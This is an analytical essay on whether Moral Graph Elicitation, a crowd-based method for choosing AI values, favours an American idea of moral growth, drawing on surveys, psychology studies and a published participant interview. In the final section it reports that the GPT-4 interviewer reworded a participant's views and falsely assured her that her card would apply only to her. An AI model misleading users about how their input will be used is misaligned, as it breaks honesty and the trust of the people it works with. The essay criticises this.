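# Do crowd judgments of "wiser" values favour one culture's idea of moral progress?

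## What it means for a crowd to judge one value wiser than another

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people would want. Most of it starts from the aim that a system should do what its user or operator intends. That aim gives little guidance when millions of people who disagree about right and wrong put moral questions to the same chatbot, so some researchers have asked the public what such a system should value. They have collected comments, run online deliberations and drafted lists of principles from the results. These methods mostly count what people already favour.

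In Moral Graph Elicitation, people judge which of two values is wiser to live by in a given situation, and researchers treat the agreed answers as a direction of moral improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) described the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tried it on 500 Americans. They found wide agreement, even about abortion. It is still an open question whether people elsewhere would recognise the same direction, or whether it reflects an American idea of moral growth.

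The designers avoided an ordinary vote, which they said picks "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They had two reasons. Values depend on circumstances, so an average loses the knowledge of which value suits which situation. People also learn, and a vote gives no extra weight to those who have learned the most.

### From an interview to an arrow

A participant first chooses one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to improve the behaviour of a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, the user asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

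A chatbot running on the language model GPT-4 then asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to answer with rules or slogans, so the chatbot may ask what good thing a rule protects, when the participant last lived by it, or what an admired person would pay attention to in such a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues base these questions on the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate talk. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

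The chatbot writes the result as a values card, a short text that states one value as a list of things a person attends to when choosing. A card is more specific than a word like "honesty". Three honest people would get different cards if one attends to how strong the evidence is, another to ways the listener might misunderstand, and the third to a bodily sense of speaking the truth. In the trial, 97% of participants got a card. Software then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

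This step already changes what people bring to it, as the designers intend. They classify "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule and pair it with a value from their interviews, which is to help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. The designers think this rewording recovers the rule's purpose, but a believer might reply that the purpose was obedience.

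To compare values, GPT-4 first groups cards that could be less wise and wiser versions of each other. It names something that both values are "really about" and works out what a person would have understood in moving from one to the other. It then uses this to write a transition story, a short first-person account of someone who used to live by one value and now lives by another. In one story, the narrator gives up discipline for curiosity. Each participant reads three stories alongside the cards and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether each narrator became wiser.

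If enough people agree that one value is wiser, the team draws an arrow to it from the other. *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, published in October 2023, lists four possible responses: a gain in wisdom, a loss, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. The team drops an arrow when a substantial minority sees the change as a loss, or when answers scatter widely across the four. Each remaining arrow is labelled with a context, such as "when advising someone in distress", and applies only in that context. A change that people judge to be a gain in wisdom for a stated context is a value upgrade, and the map of values and upgrades is the moral graph.

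### The definition of "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" in a technical sense. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, after learning to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was important about B all along, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or A may be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls more comprehensive, meaning that it balances B against other things that matter. For example, a fuller idea of respect might settle when to be honest and when to be tactful. If a person simply comes to care about something else, the designers call this a shift in focus, and it should not produce an arrow between the two values.

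The definition appeals to anyone worried about imposing a morality because it needs no ultimate principle, such as maximising happiness, and each comparison is only between two values in one situation.

The definition concerns a person who has learned to live by the new value and finds the old one unnecessary, but the voters judge an invented narrator, after reading a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that nothing guarantees that participants use "wiser" in the intended sense. An arrow therefore means that most readers found a particular story of moral growth convincing. That is some evidence about wisdom, but also about which stories of growth a public finds familiar.

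### How PageRank picks a winner

Training a model requires knowing which value should guide it in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues identify that value with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Just as a page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it, a value in a moral graph scores highly if arrows point to it from values that have received arrows.

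A chain in the 2023 report shows the effect. Participants thought it better for ChatGPT to help people find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and better still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. Suppose all three values share one context, with one arrow from "list" to "explore" and one from "explore" to "think critically". The last two values each have one incoming arrow, so counting arrows ties them, but PageRank ranks "think critically" higher.

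Klingefjord and colleagues explain the algorithm by example and print no formula. The standard one is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u)

where N is the number of values, the sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrow spreads its score evenly over all N. Call the share that every value gets regardless of arrows t. "List" has only t. "Explore" has t plus 0.85 of the score of "list", or 1.85t. "Think critically" has t plus 0.85 of that, or about 2.57t. The three scores must add up to 1, so t is about 0.18 and "think critically" wins with 0.47.

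Now imagine a second crowd that agrees about the list but not about critical thinking. The scores come out as follows.

| Value | Both arrows as described | Second arrow missing | Second arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List viewpoints | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Explore options | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Think critically | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Changing one of the example's two arrows is enough to change the winner. A large graph with many routes to the same value would be less sensitive to a single change, but the direction of each arrow matters because the algorithm passes each local judgment on to everything further along the chain. The algorithm also assumes that people who prefer the second value to the first and the third to the second would accept the third over the first. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seems to hold for one step and needs more research beyond that.

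They count the amplification as a strength because it can give more weight to the judgment of people with experience. In 60 of the abortion interviews, participants said that they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they most often expressed was "Informed Autonomy". As more arrows came in, that value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. A critic who suspects the method of a liberal bias will notice that the value that rose is about autonomy. One example cannot show whether it rose because experienced people know better or because Americans find autonomy persuasive, and both explanations could be true.

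### The American trial

The team recruited the 500 participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies, and the group matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed a loop in only one small place. The 2023 report lists 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, two of which the team discarded because people disagreed about the direction. The two publications give different totals, presumably because the team counted at different stages, but both describe very little open conflict.

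Some of that agreement comes from the study's design. The interview softens slogans before participants compare values, and GPT-4 proposes only pairs in which one value seems plausibly wiser than the other. But in some cases, a Republican and a Democrat who had backed different values both judged the same third value wiser than their own. This is evidence against the idea that the arrows record one party's opinions. It is weaker evidence against cultural bias, because Republicans and Democrats share a country and most of its stories about how people mature.

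In their abstract, Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants "felt well represented by the process". The figure probably comes from a closing survey question that asked whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as agreement. A high score on that question means that people felt the cards and votes reflected them, but not that they approved of the whole graph.

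The other figure, 89%, has been described in several ways. According to the main text, the researchers showed participants their own value with two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position; 89% said yes. In an appendix, they write that they asked people whose value had ranked as less wise whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. These are different questions put to different groups, and someone can think their value's position is fair without endorsing the winning value over it. The abstract has a looser version, that participants thought the final graph fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) widens it again to agreement that "both the process and the output were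 fair". The main text's description is the safest to rely on because it includes both what participants saw and how they answered. On that reading, the figure shows that people accepted where their own value stood among its neighbours, but not that 89% of those whose value lost changed their minds.

No one had used a model trained on the graph. The 2023 report predicts that satisfaction will probably fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

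The largest limit is geographical. Klingefjord and colleagues included only Americans because of cost, and they write that it "remains to be seen" how well the method works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The 2023 report already set the goal of a single model that people all around the world can consider wise, and it proposed a global run with 100 questions instead of three. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed larger and more diverse populations as an open research question.

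The team does have a reason to expect agreement abroad. International surveys find sharp differences on questions such as whether society depends too much on science and too little on faith. The 2023 report argues that these surveys don't cover what faith or science protects in a person's life, and that answers to that deeper question might converge. This is a reasonable conjecture, but a trial in one country cannot test it. The United States is also awkward to generalise from because it is one of the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies that *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) describes as overrepresented in psychological research.

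### How a culture could get into an arrow

An arrow's direction is specific to a culture if an equally informed crowd from elsewhere would reverse the arrow or not draw it at all. The crowds must be equally informed because otherwise they may be judging different situations. If parents in another country prefer discipline because a single exam there decides a child's future, the same Americans might agree with them after learning about the exam. The relevant case is when both crowds understand the situation and still disagree about which change was growth.

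Such a direction could come from the people who judge. Five hundred Americans judge a story from American experience, and a sample that represents the country reflects whatever its citizens have in common. This source is the easiest to investigate because researchers can keep the same interview and stories and recruit people from another country.

It could also come from the instrument, by which I mean the chatbot, the card format and the stories taken together.

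Replacing the crowd would not remove this source of bias, because people in Lagos would still be reading GPT-4's version of a convincing change of heart. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories are open to model bias, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT aligned strongly with American cultural norms. The interview may matter as much as the stories. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in its title, so a quarter of an hour with a chatbot may alter the values it is supposed to record. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes a check that the interviewer is not planting values in people's minds, but the check is done by the same interviewer that might have planted them. A commenter on the team's forum announcement,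 *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, asked whether they had data on what happens when the process changes in sensible ways. This question matters, but the published trial doesn't answer it because it used only one version of the method.

The idea of wisdom itself is the hardest source of bias to detect. Each arrow stands for a move from one value to another, after which the person no longer needs the old one. Someone who keeps the same promise for sixty years, through doubt and temptation, produces no arrow, although many people would call that person wise. The format allows conservative conclusions, since a story could run from self-expression to duty, but it limits wisdom to changes that an individual can put into words. Edelman and colleagues defend this kind of structure by comparing it to a grammar, which constrains how people express values but not which values they hold.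 That comparison depends on form being separable from content, and a grammar that required every sentence to describe personal growth would not be neutral about growth.

### Three objections, and what an origin can prove

A conservative can object that inherited practices reflect more experience than any one person can explain. Rules about family, worship or authority may work well for reasons that their followers cannot state in an interview, and a method that rewards the best-explained value will tend to rank a new, well-explained value above such a rule. On this view, the arrows marking which value is wiser may point the wrong way, and a large majority makes the mistake more dangerous.

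The communitarian objection is that the method makes values look like something each person creates privately, because participants explain what feels meaningful while alone with a chatbot. Communitarians hold that people learn what matters through membership in families, congregations and nations, and that some obligations bind them whether or not they chose them. The objection has some force because Taylor, whose philosophy the method borrows, is often counted among the communitarians.

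Moral relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a moral framework, and that more than one framework is acceptable. On this view, the American arrows may be correct by American standards, and opposite arrows from another society could be correct by that society's standards. It would be a mistake to call either set moral progress without saying for whom. This is hard to reconcile with the conservative complaint, because if relativists are right, the American crowd can't have missed a fact about wisdom that holds independently of any framework.

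None of the three objections succeeds merely by showing where an arrow came from, because a judgment can begin in one culture and still be right. Quakers in Britain and North America did much to start the organised campaign against slavery, and their religious history helps to explain why they saw the wrong when many of their neighbours did not. That history gives nobody a reason to think slavery acceptable. Wide agreement doesn't make a judgment right either, since many societies accepted slavery for centuries and it was still unjust. Meaning Labs describes the moral graph as a map of which values a community thinks wisest, and such a map can be accurate even where the community is mistaken.

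Origins can still weaken a particular argument. Suppose the main reason for trusting an arrow is that nearly everyone who considered it agreed. If an equally informed crowd elsewhere would have agreed on the opposite, that reason loses most of its force. A defender of the arrow needs another reason, such as a fact the second crowd overlooked or a harm it had learned not to see. The defender may well find one, but the argument then rests on that fact or harm rather than on the number of people who voted.

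## From discipline to curiosity: liberal and conservative judgments of the same change

One arrow in the American moral graph runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". Pollsters have asked Americans for decades whether they would prefer a curious child or a well-mannered one, and liberals and conservatives tend to answer differently. The arrow is therefore a good test of whether the trial found a direction of growth that both sides accept or recorded one side's idea of growth.

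The arrow from discipline to curiosity comes from Klingefjord and colleagues' question about the ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and it applies "when motivation is an issue". Under the discipline card, ChatGPT should look for inspiring examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling it and the sense of achievement it brings. Under the curiosity card, it should look for moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide the user towards their passions. The researchers explain that both values aim at a sense of achievement and that curiosity produces it more effectively. Participants judged neither curiosity nor a third value, a healthy family environment, wiser than the other, and the researchers count a move between those two as a shift in focus.

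Participants read a story whose narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spends hours reading about it without needing discipline, and concludes that curiosity brings growth "in a more enjoyable and sustainable way". The story does not involve a parent or child.

A conservative parent could agree that this narrator had learned something and still think a ten-year-old has to do homework that bores him. The boy in the scenario already spends all his time on something he likes, and his parent is asking about the things he doesn't like, but the story contains no dull task. The designers' definition of "wiser" also requires that someone who has learned to live by curiosity no longer needs discipline in that context. That may be true of an evening with an astronomy book, but anyone who wants to understand orbits will eventually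 have to work through some tedious mathematics.

In its summary, *OpenAI x DFT* claims more than the vote showed. It reports that participants found it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to engage in "just disciplining the child". Disciplining a child usually means punishment or control, but the losing card was about role models and achievement. Many parents would give up punishment and control and still want their children to have role models and achieve things.

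### Curiosity, manners and obedience in surveys

Since 1992 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, has asked people which of two qualities is more important in a child. The pairs are curiosity or good manners, obedience or self-reliance, independence or respect for elders, and being considerate or being well behaved. Political scientists use the answers to measure authoritarianism, meaning a preference for order and conformity over personal autonomy. The questions are useful because they mention no party or policy. Conservatives choose manners and obedience more often than liberals do. Black Americans also choose them more often than white Americans, yet mostly vote Democratic, so the same answer doesn't have the same political meaning in every group.

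The trial's arrow points towards the answer that liberals prefer, but the trial's question was not quite the same as the survey's. The card describes discipline as a way of getting things done, which a self-reliant child needs as much as an obedient one. Someone could choose good manners over curiosity in the survey and still accept that curiosity motivates people better than discipline. The designers hoped to find this kind of agreement by tying values to contexts. It is narrower than the agreement they reported, because it concerns what motivates people and leaves open what children owe their parents.

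The World Values Survey gives respondents in dozens of countries a list of qualities and lets them choose up to five that children should learn at home. The list has included independence, imagination, hard work and obedience, so a person can choose both independence and obedience. Nigerians choose obedience far more often than Swedes, but Chinese respondents often choose independence and seldom choose obedience, so the answers don't simply separate the West from everyone else. In most countries, including the United States, only a minority choose imagination, the item closest to curiosity. Americans are much more likely to choose hard work.

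Americans therefore favour something like discipline over something like curiosity when they choose from a list, but they made the opposite judgment when they read the astronomy story. Both results can be right. Parents may leave imagination off the list because they think children already have plenty of it, and a quality can be worth teaching without being the wisest thing to rely on. Still, the form of the question matters a great deal, so it would be rash to treat the arrow as a summary of what American parents believe.

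The psychologist Ruth Chao gave another reason for caution in 1994. Researchers had often described Chinese parents as authoritarian, a style they associated with poor school results among white American children, yet Chinese children did well at school. Chao argued that this description left out the Chinese idea of "training", in which a parent's strictness comes with close involvement and sacrifice. One word for it, *guan*, means both "to govern" and "to care for". She found that immigrant Chinese mothers agreed more with statements about training than European American mothers did, even after she allowed for education and scores on the standard measures of parenting style.

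In the astronomy story, discipline is a lonely effort that wears the narrator out. A mother who thinks of discipline as something a devoted parent does with a child might reject this description before she reached the comparison with curiosity. Or she might vote yes, since a parent can train a child and still hope that interest will take over.

### Did Republicans and Democrats agree?

Part of the team's evidence of agreement across parties is a survey taken after the trial. Republicans said even more strongly than Democrats that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They were also more likely to say that the process had clarified their thinking and that they would trust it to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats reported a larger gain in respect for other participants.

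These answers count against the worry that conservatives would feel a liberal chatbot had talked them out of their views. But we can learn very little from them about any particular arrow, because a Republican who read the astronomy story and answered no also cast a vote that expressed what they cared about.

Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values in the interviews, and the team searched its data for a Republican and a Democrat who agreed that a third value was wiser than their own. One person from each party is enough for a match, so the search could succeed even if nine in ten Republicans had said the third value was not wiser. Comparing how often each party judged it wiser would be a much better test.

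Neither the 2023 report nor the 2024 paper gives the votes on the discipline arrow by party. The team has released its data and code, so a count is possible in principle, but the numbers would be very small. With three stories each, 500 people cast at most 1,500 votes. That is an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows, and fewer after excluding votes for rejected candidates, though some arrows may have had many more votes than others.

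The voters on a given arrow weren't chosen at random either. For each participant, software chose the three stories closest to the value they had expressed, so the people who judged discipline against curiosity had mostly talked about something similar. The 500 participants matched the country's party split, but the 15 or so who judged one arrow may not have.

Suppose that 15 voters include six Democrats, five Republicans and four independents, and that five of the Democrats (83%) and two of the Republicans (40%) say yes. Even if party made no difference, at least five of the seven yes votes from these partisans would come from Democrats about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 60%, researchers would need roughly 80 voters from each party on the same arrow. Pooling the votes from every arrow would give larger numbers, but a Republican objection on one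 subject could then cancel out a Democratic objection on another.

A larger crowd would not solve the problem if researchers looked only at the total. Imagine one that is 40% Democrat, 35% Republican and 25% independent, in which 90% of Democrats, 45% of Republicans and 70% of independents say that the narrator became wiser. The overall share is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.69

In this invented example, more than two thirds of the crowd says yes but most Republicans do not, so a crowd of only these Republicans would not produce a majority for yes. The real Republicans may have liked the astronomy story as much as everyone else, but we can't tell from the total alone.

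### Which arrows the team dropped

Only 2 of 71 candidate arrows failed because people disputed their direction, which is the strongest figure in favour of agreement. How much agreement it implies depends on the rule for drawing an arrow, which the team has described in two ways.

The 2023 rule rejects an arrow if a substantial minority sees a loss of wisdom, or if votes are spread widely across the four possible answers (high entropy). In the 2024 paper, voters can answer only yes, no or not sure, and a majority must agree for an arrow to be accepted.

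The invented crowd easily passes the 2024 rule. The 2023 rule would remove the arrow if the other 31% all see a loss of wisdom, because they are surely a substantial minority. If they see an unrelated concern instead, nobody is voting for the opposite direction, and the arrow might stay.

The entropy test does not settle this, because it measures scatter rather than opposition. The usual formula is

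H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of voters who gave each answer. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if the four answers are equally common. When 69% see a gain and 31% see a loss, H is 0.89. When 69% see a gain and the rest split evenly among the other three answers, it rises to 1.38. A united opposition therefore looks more orderly than a crowd with assorted doubts, and the team needed the separate test for a minority to catch it. The 2023 report gives no cut-off for either test and refers readers to the code.

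The wording in the 2024 paper also makes "no" harder to interpret. A conservative who thinks the narrator has lost something important would answer no to dispute the arrow's direction. A liberal who thinks the narrator merely found a hobby would also answer no, but out of doubt that there should be an arrow at all.

Leaving out disputed arrows is a sensible precaution for a team training a model, since it avoids pushing the model towards one side of an ongoing argument. But the finished graph then shows more agreement than exists among the public that produced it. If 30 of 100 candidate arrows had divided the crowd and the team had dropped them all, a reader would have seen broad agreement on the remaining 70 and no sign of the other 30.

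In the trial the losses were far smaller, at two of 71 candidates, or about 3%. Klingefjord and colleagues put the share of omitted conflicts at about 4%, so dropping arrows cannot explain most of the agreement. However, the 71 candidates included only those with enough votes to consider, and the rule measures opposition across the whole group of voters, so it would not show whether most of the opponents belonged to one party.

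An omitted arrow also affects the model. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a graph with such gaps is pluralistic and leaves the choice to the model's discretion. If earlier training has already biased the model towards curiosity, it could keep recommending curiosity to parents even though no votes support that advice.

### Which changes reveal the "true self"

A series of psychology experiments comes close to making the missing comparison between parties. Participants read about a person who changed and judge whether the change came from the person's "true self", meaning the most essential part of who they are. Judging whether the person became wiser is a different task, but in both cases people decide whether someone else's change was growth or a departure from what matters.

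Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see the true self in changes they considered morally good than in changes they considered bad. In their second study, with 201 participants, they tested whether this judgment depended on participants' own political values. Four of the imaginary people in the study changed in ways conservatives would favour, for example from atheist to religious or from unpatriotic to patriotic. Another four changed in ways liberals would favour, for example from sexist to egalitarian or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in the changes that matched their own values, though the difference was small.

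In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the study with 803 Americans and found a much stronger pattern. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that something deep inside the person had always called them to the new way of life. The average ratings were as follows.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
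|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

If these ratings were votes on arrows, liberals and conservatives would often draw the arrows in opposite directions. But their ratings are closer on the liberal changes, where they differ by about half a point, than on the conservative ones, where they differ by almost two points. A rule that keeps widely accepted changes and drops disputed ones could therefore keep more of the liberal changes, even if it treats every participant equally.

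Part of this lopsidedness comes from the examples. The liberal list included a greedy person who became generous and someone who stopped vandalising abortion clinics, and few conservatives would object to either change. The conservative list included a change from homosexuality to heterosexuality, which many liberals would not regard as an improvement. Different examples might shrink or reverse the lopsidedness. The outcome of a moral graph likewise depends on which pairs of values people vote on.

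Lee and Feldman recruited almost twice as many liberals as conservatives, and in the whole sample liberal changes scored 5.88 and conservative changes 5.51. Giving the two groups equal weight and excluding everyone else changes the scores to 5.84 and 5.76, so most of the apparent preference for liberal changes came from the political mix of the participants. The American trial guarded against this by matching its participants to the country's political make-up, but its crowd would still be a poor guide to judgments in a country with a different mix.

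Lee and Feldman also asked whether each change conformed to social norms. Participants were somewhat more likely to see the true self in changes they thought conformed, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.30 for the political examples. These correlations are modest and don't show that norms caused the judgments, but they fit the suspicion that people are more easily convinced that a change is personal growth when its result is what their society expects.

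The moral graph's designers can fairly reply that their interviews try to look past blunt political labels like these. A participant in the true-self study learns that an atheist became religious, but not what the person found in religion. A values card and a story might explain that, and a liberal might then recognise the change as growth. The experiments show that Americans can disagree about the direction of growth when they see the labels, but not whether they would still disagree without them.

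In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether the basic pattern was peculiar to Americans. They gave the same kind of story to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. In one, a man called Omar begins either to treat ethnic minorities with respect or to mistreat them. The researchers also asked participants to complete 20 sentences beginning "I am", and confirmed that the Americans described themselves more by their own traits and less by their relationships and groups than the other three samples did.

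In all four countries, participants were more likely to credit the true self with good changes than with bad ones, and the size of that difference did not vary significantly between countries. But the countries differed in how often participants credited the true self with good changes. Out of four such changes, participants credited it with an average of 2.51 in the United States, 2.15 in Russia, 1.77 in Singapore and 1.68 in Colombia.

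This is some of the best evidence that a story of personal growth can make sense far from America. But it covers only changes that nearly everyone would call good or bad, and leaves out the partisan examples that divide Americans. People everywhere may believe that a good person is waiting to emerge and still disagree about whether that person is curious or dutiful. The shared belief would then make each crowd more confident in its own arrows without bringing different crowds' arrows into agreement.

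The samples were also narrow. Participants outside the United States came from universities, and 68 of the 170 in Singapore failed an attention check. The samples covered only four countries, and De Freitas and colleagues hoped for later tests in small-scale societies, such as those of hunter-gatherers and herders. More broadly, a contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* writes that many anthropologists find the contrast between "independent" Western cultures and "interdependent" ones too vague to be worth discussing.

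### Is the disagreement about principles or about sides?

Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory to explain why political opponents often talk past each other. It divides moral intuitions into five groups: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, group loyalty, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies, using several methods, which found that liberals relied on the first two much more than on the other three, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

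The theory suggests that if conservatives object to the curiosity arrow, they will probably object to the part of its definition that says a person who has learned curiosity can do without discipline. Conservatives in these studies cared about harm and fairness as well as authority, so there is no reason to expect them to think curiosity is bad for children. A story about a happy amateur astronomer makes the part about discipline easy to overlook.

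Later critics have questioned whether the two sides really have different moral principles. Some of the questions that measure the foundations mention a group or authority, and people may be reacting to those. One item asks whether someone's action "showed love for his or her country". A liberal who gives this little weight may be loyal to friends or a trade union but dislike patriotic language. On this account, much of the divide is a conflict between political groups, and it would shrink if the questions mentioned groups and authorities that both sides liked. The criticism applies less to the child-rearing questions, which name no country or leader and still divide Americans.

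Some differences between American liberals and conservatives resemble differences between countries. A post on the website The Righteous Mind describes a test in which people see three things, such as a scarf, a mitten and a hand, and choose the two that belong together. Westerners tend to put the scarf with the mitten because both are clothing. People in China and the Middle East more often put the mitten with the hand because a mitten goes on a hand. American conservatives choose pairs like the mitten and hand more often than American liberals do, though still less than half the time.

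Agreement from conservatives is therefore slightly better evidence about other cultures than agreement from liberals alone. But it can't replace a trial abroad, because most conservatives in the test still sorted objects in the typical Western way, and sorting objects is very different from judging how to raise a child.

Critics of moral foundations theory also give the designers an argument. If liberals and conservatives differ mainly over whom to obey or be loyal to, an interview that leaves out the country and the church could bring out a value they share. But some parents think that learning to obey is good for a child, whatever the order is. If a chatbot turned that belief into a card about role models and a sense of achievement, it would remove the disagreement before anyone voted.

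## From religious adherence to personal growth: one Christian participant's interview

Klingefjord and colleagues published one participant's complete interview with the chatbot from the trial. The participant chose the question from the Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have one. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that "you would be committing murder". A language model later rated this the most ideological of the first answers to the abortion question. Her interview ended with the card "Religious Adherence", and other participants' votes put another card, "Faith-anchored Personal Growth", above it.

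### What the chatbot kept and lost

The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in acting on religious teachings. This summary left out what she had said about the baby's pain and soul. The chatbot then asked for a personal story about a decision she had based on those values, although she had been talking about what an abortion does to someone else.

She argued that God forbids killing, that people in ancient times knew how to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the law. One could dispute this on religious grounds, since many translators render the commandment as a ban on murder, and Jewish law draws on a passage in Exodus about a miscarriage to give a fetus a different status from a person already born. The chatbot said that faith strongly influenced her decisions and asked again for an example, without disputing or recording her argument.

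This time she gave one. In college, when she was already a Christian, she thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about" herself. The chatbot said she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith, which she hadn't said. She had confessed to a fault, and the chatbot sympathised with her about a difficult time.

She then said that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. The chatbot concluded from this that she valued maturing and reflection, which can change a person's perspective. Its summary left out the direction of her change, so a woman who had grown out of opposing abortion could have received the same one.

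The direction matters because her own account is a transition story, in which she moves from self-concern to obedience. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real stories from participants' chats might one day replace the ones GPT-4 writes. Hers would be a good candidate, and voters who read it might judge obedience to the Bible to be the wiser value.

When the chatbot asked which feelings or thoughts stood out, she said she now thinks about how others would feel. She also remembered being scared and worried, and not considering the full outcome of her actions. The chatbot then listed her fear and worry among the things she attends to when making decisions, although in her story they were part of a decision she thinks she would have got wrong.

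She added that these considerations would help her if she remembered to look to the Bible, which she said tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. The chatbot replied that she consulted religious texts "in addition to" her feelings and the other considerations. Its summary treated the Bible as one more consideration, when she had made the others depend on it.

The card she then saw instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It also instructs ChatGPT to look for feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering, and situations where the beliefs guide decisions. This keeps her loyalty to a religion and her sense that disobedience has consequences, but leaves out God, Jesus, the Bible, the baby and the sacredness of life. The merging software may be partly responsible. It runs before a participant sees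 the card, so the wording may have come from another participant's interview.

She replied "Yes exactly", then added that this held only if the user was a Christian. She believes that Jesus is the only way to God, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own religion would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. This was misleading, because the aim in *OpenAI x DFT* is one model for people of every ideology and culture, and a card about users' "religious beliefs" covers a Muslim user as well as a Christian one.

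The participant first said no to the card. When the chatbot asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the published card does not include her condition.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Joe Edelman, one of the method's designers, says that some people begin by calling abortion murder and within minutes tell a very different story about what matters to them. This woman's story did become more personal, but her last messages are as uncompromising about religious truth as her first was about abortion, and most of the softening is in the chatbot's summaries. Edelman and colleagues also write that people who wanted a reply citing the Bible against abortion cared, on reflection, about trusted mentors and the girl's personal relationship with faith and conscience.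 That may be true of other participants, but this one mentions neither mentors nor conscience.

### The arrow to "Faith-anchored Personal Growth"

"Faith-anchored Personal Growth" won the part of the graph that deals with religion. Under this card, ChatGPT should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. The card still includes faith, but it conveys much less of the idea that she could fail to live up to it. "Religious Adherence" at least implied a standard outside the girl, since a person can break a religion's rules.

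The participant's own past shows that, for her, the arrow from religious adherence to personal growth fails the designers' own test for "wiser". In college she was a Christian with a conscience, and she would have had the abortion anyway. If ChatGPT had asked her then what her faith meant to her, she might well have reached the decision she now regards as killing. By her account, she needed the Bible's instruction, and she would say she still does.

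Klingefjord and colleagues do not report whether she accepted the winning card. They write that most people who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winner in their branch, citing the appendix's version of the 89% figure. But even that version covers everyone whose value lost, ideological or not. If one in ten of them had begun with an ideological answer, all of those people could have rejected the winner and the total accepting it could still have been about 90%.

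### Rules, slogans and the ideology score

The designers have a good reason to look beneath people's first answers. Edelman and colleagues point out that a phrase like "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" may show only which side a person is on, or stand for a complicated view about safety or children. If a team trained a model on such phrases, whoever ran the best campaign would have the most influence over it.

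Something can go on a values card only if a person regards attending to it as part of living well, so rules and commands don't qualify. *OpenAI x DFT* groups religious rules with slogans as "ideological commitments", and Edelman and colleagues list "follow Biblical teachings" next to "pro-choice" and "pro-life" as ideological blanket statements. But a rule is not always a slogan. This participant supported her view that hers applied to abortion with an argument about ancient medicine.

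The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design post, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, gives a more extreme example. A person who arrives with the "bad value" of white supremacy should leave with something relatable, such as "protecting my community". No one would want a chatbot to learn white supremacy, but a white supremacist and a civil rights campaigner could both endorse the reworded card while disagreeing completely about who belongs to the community. Agreement between cards may therefore be weak evidence of agreement between the people who hold them.

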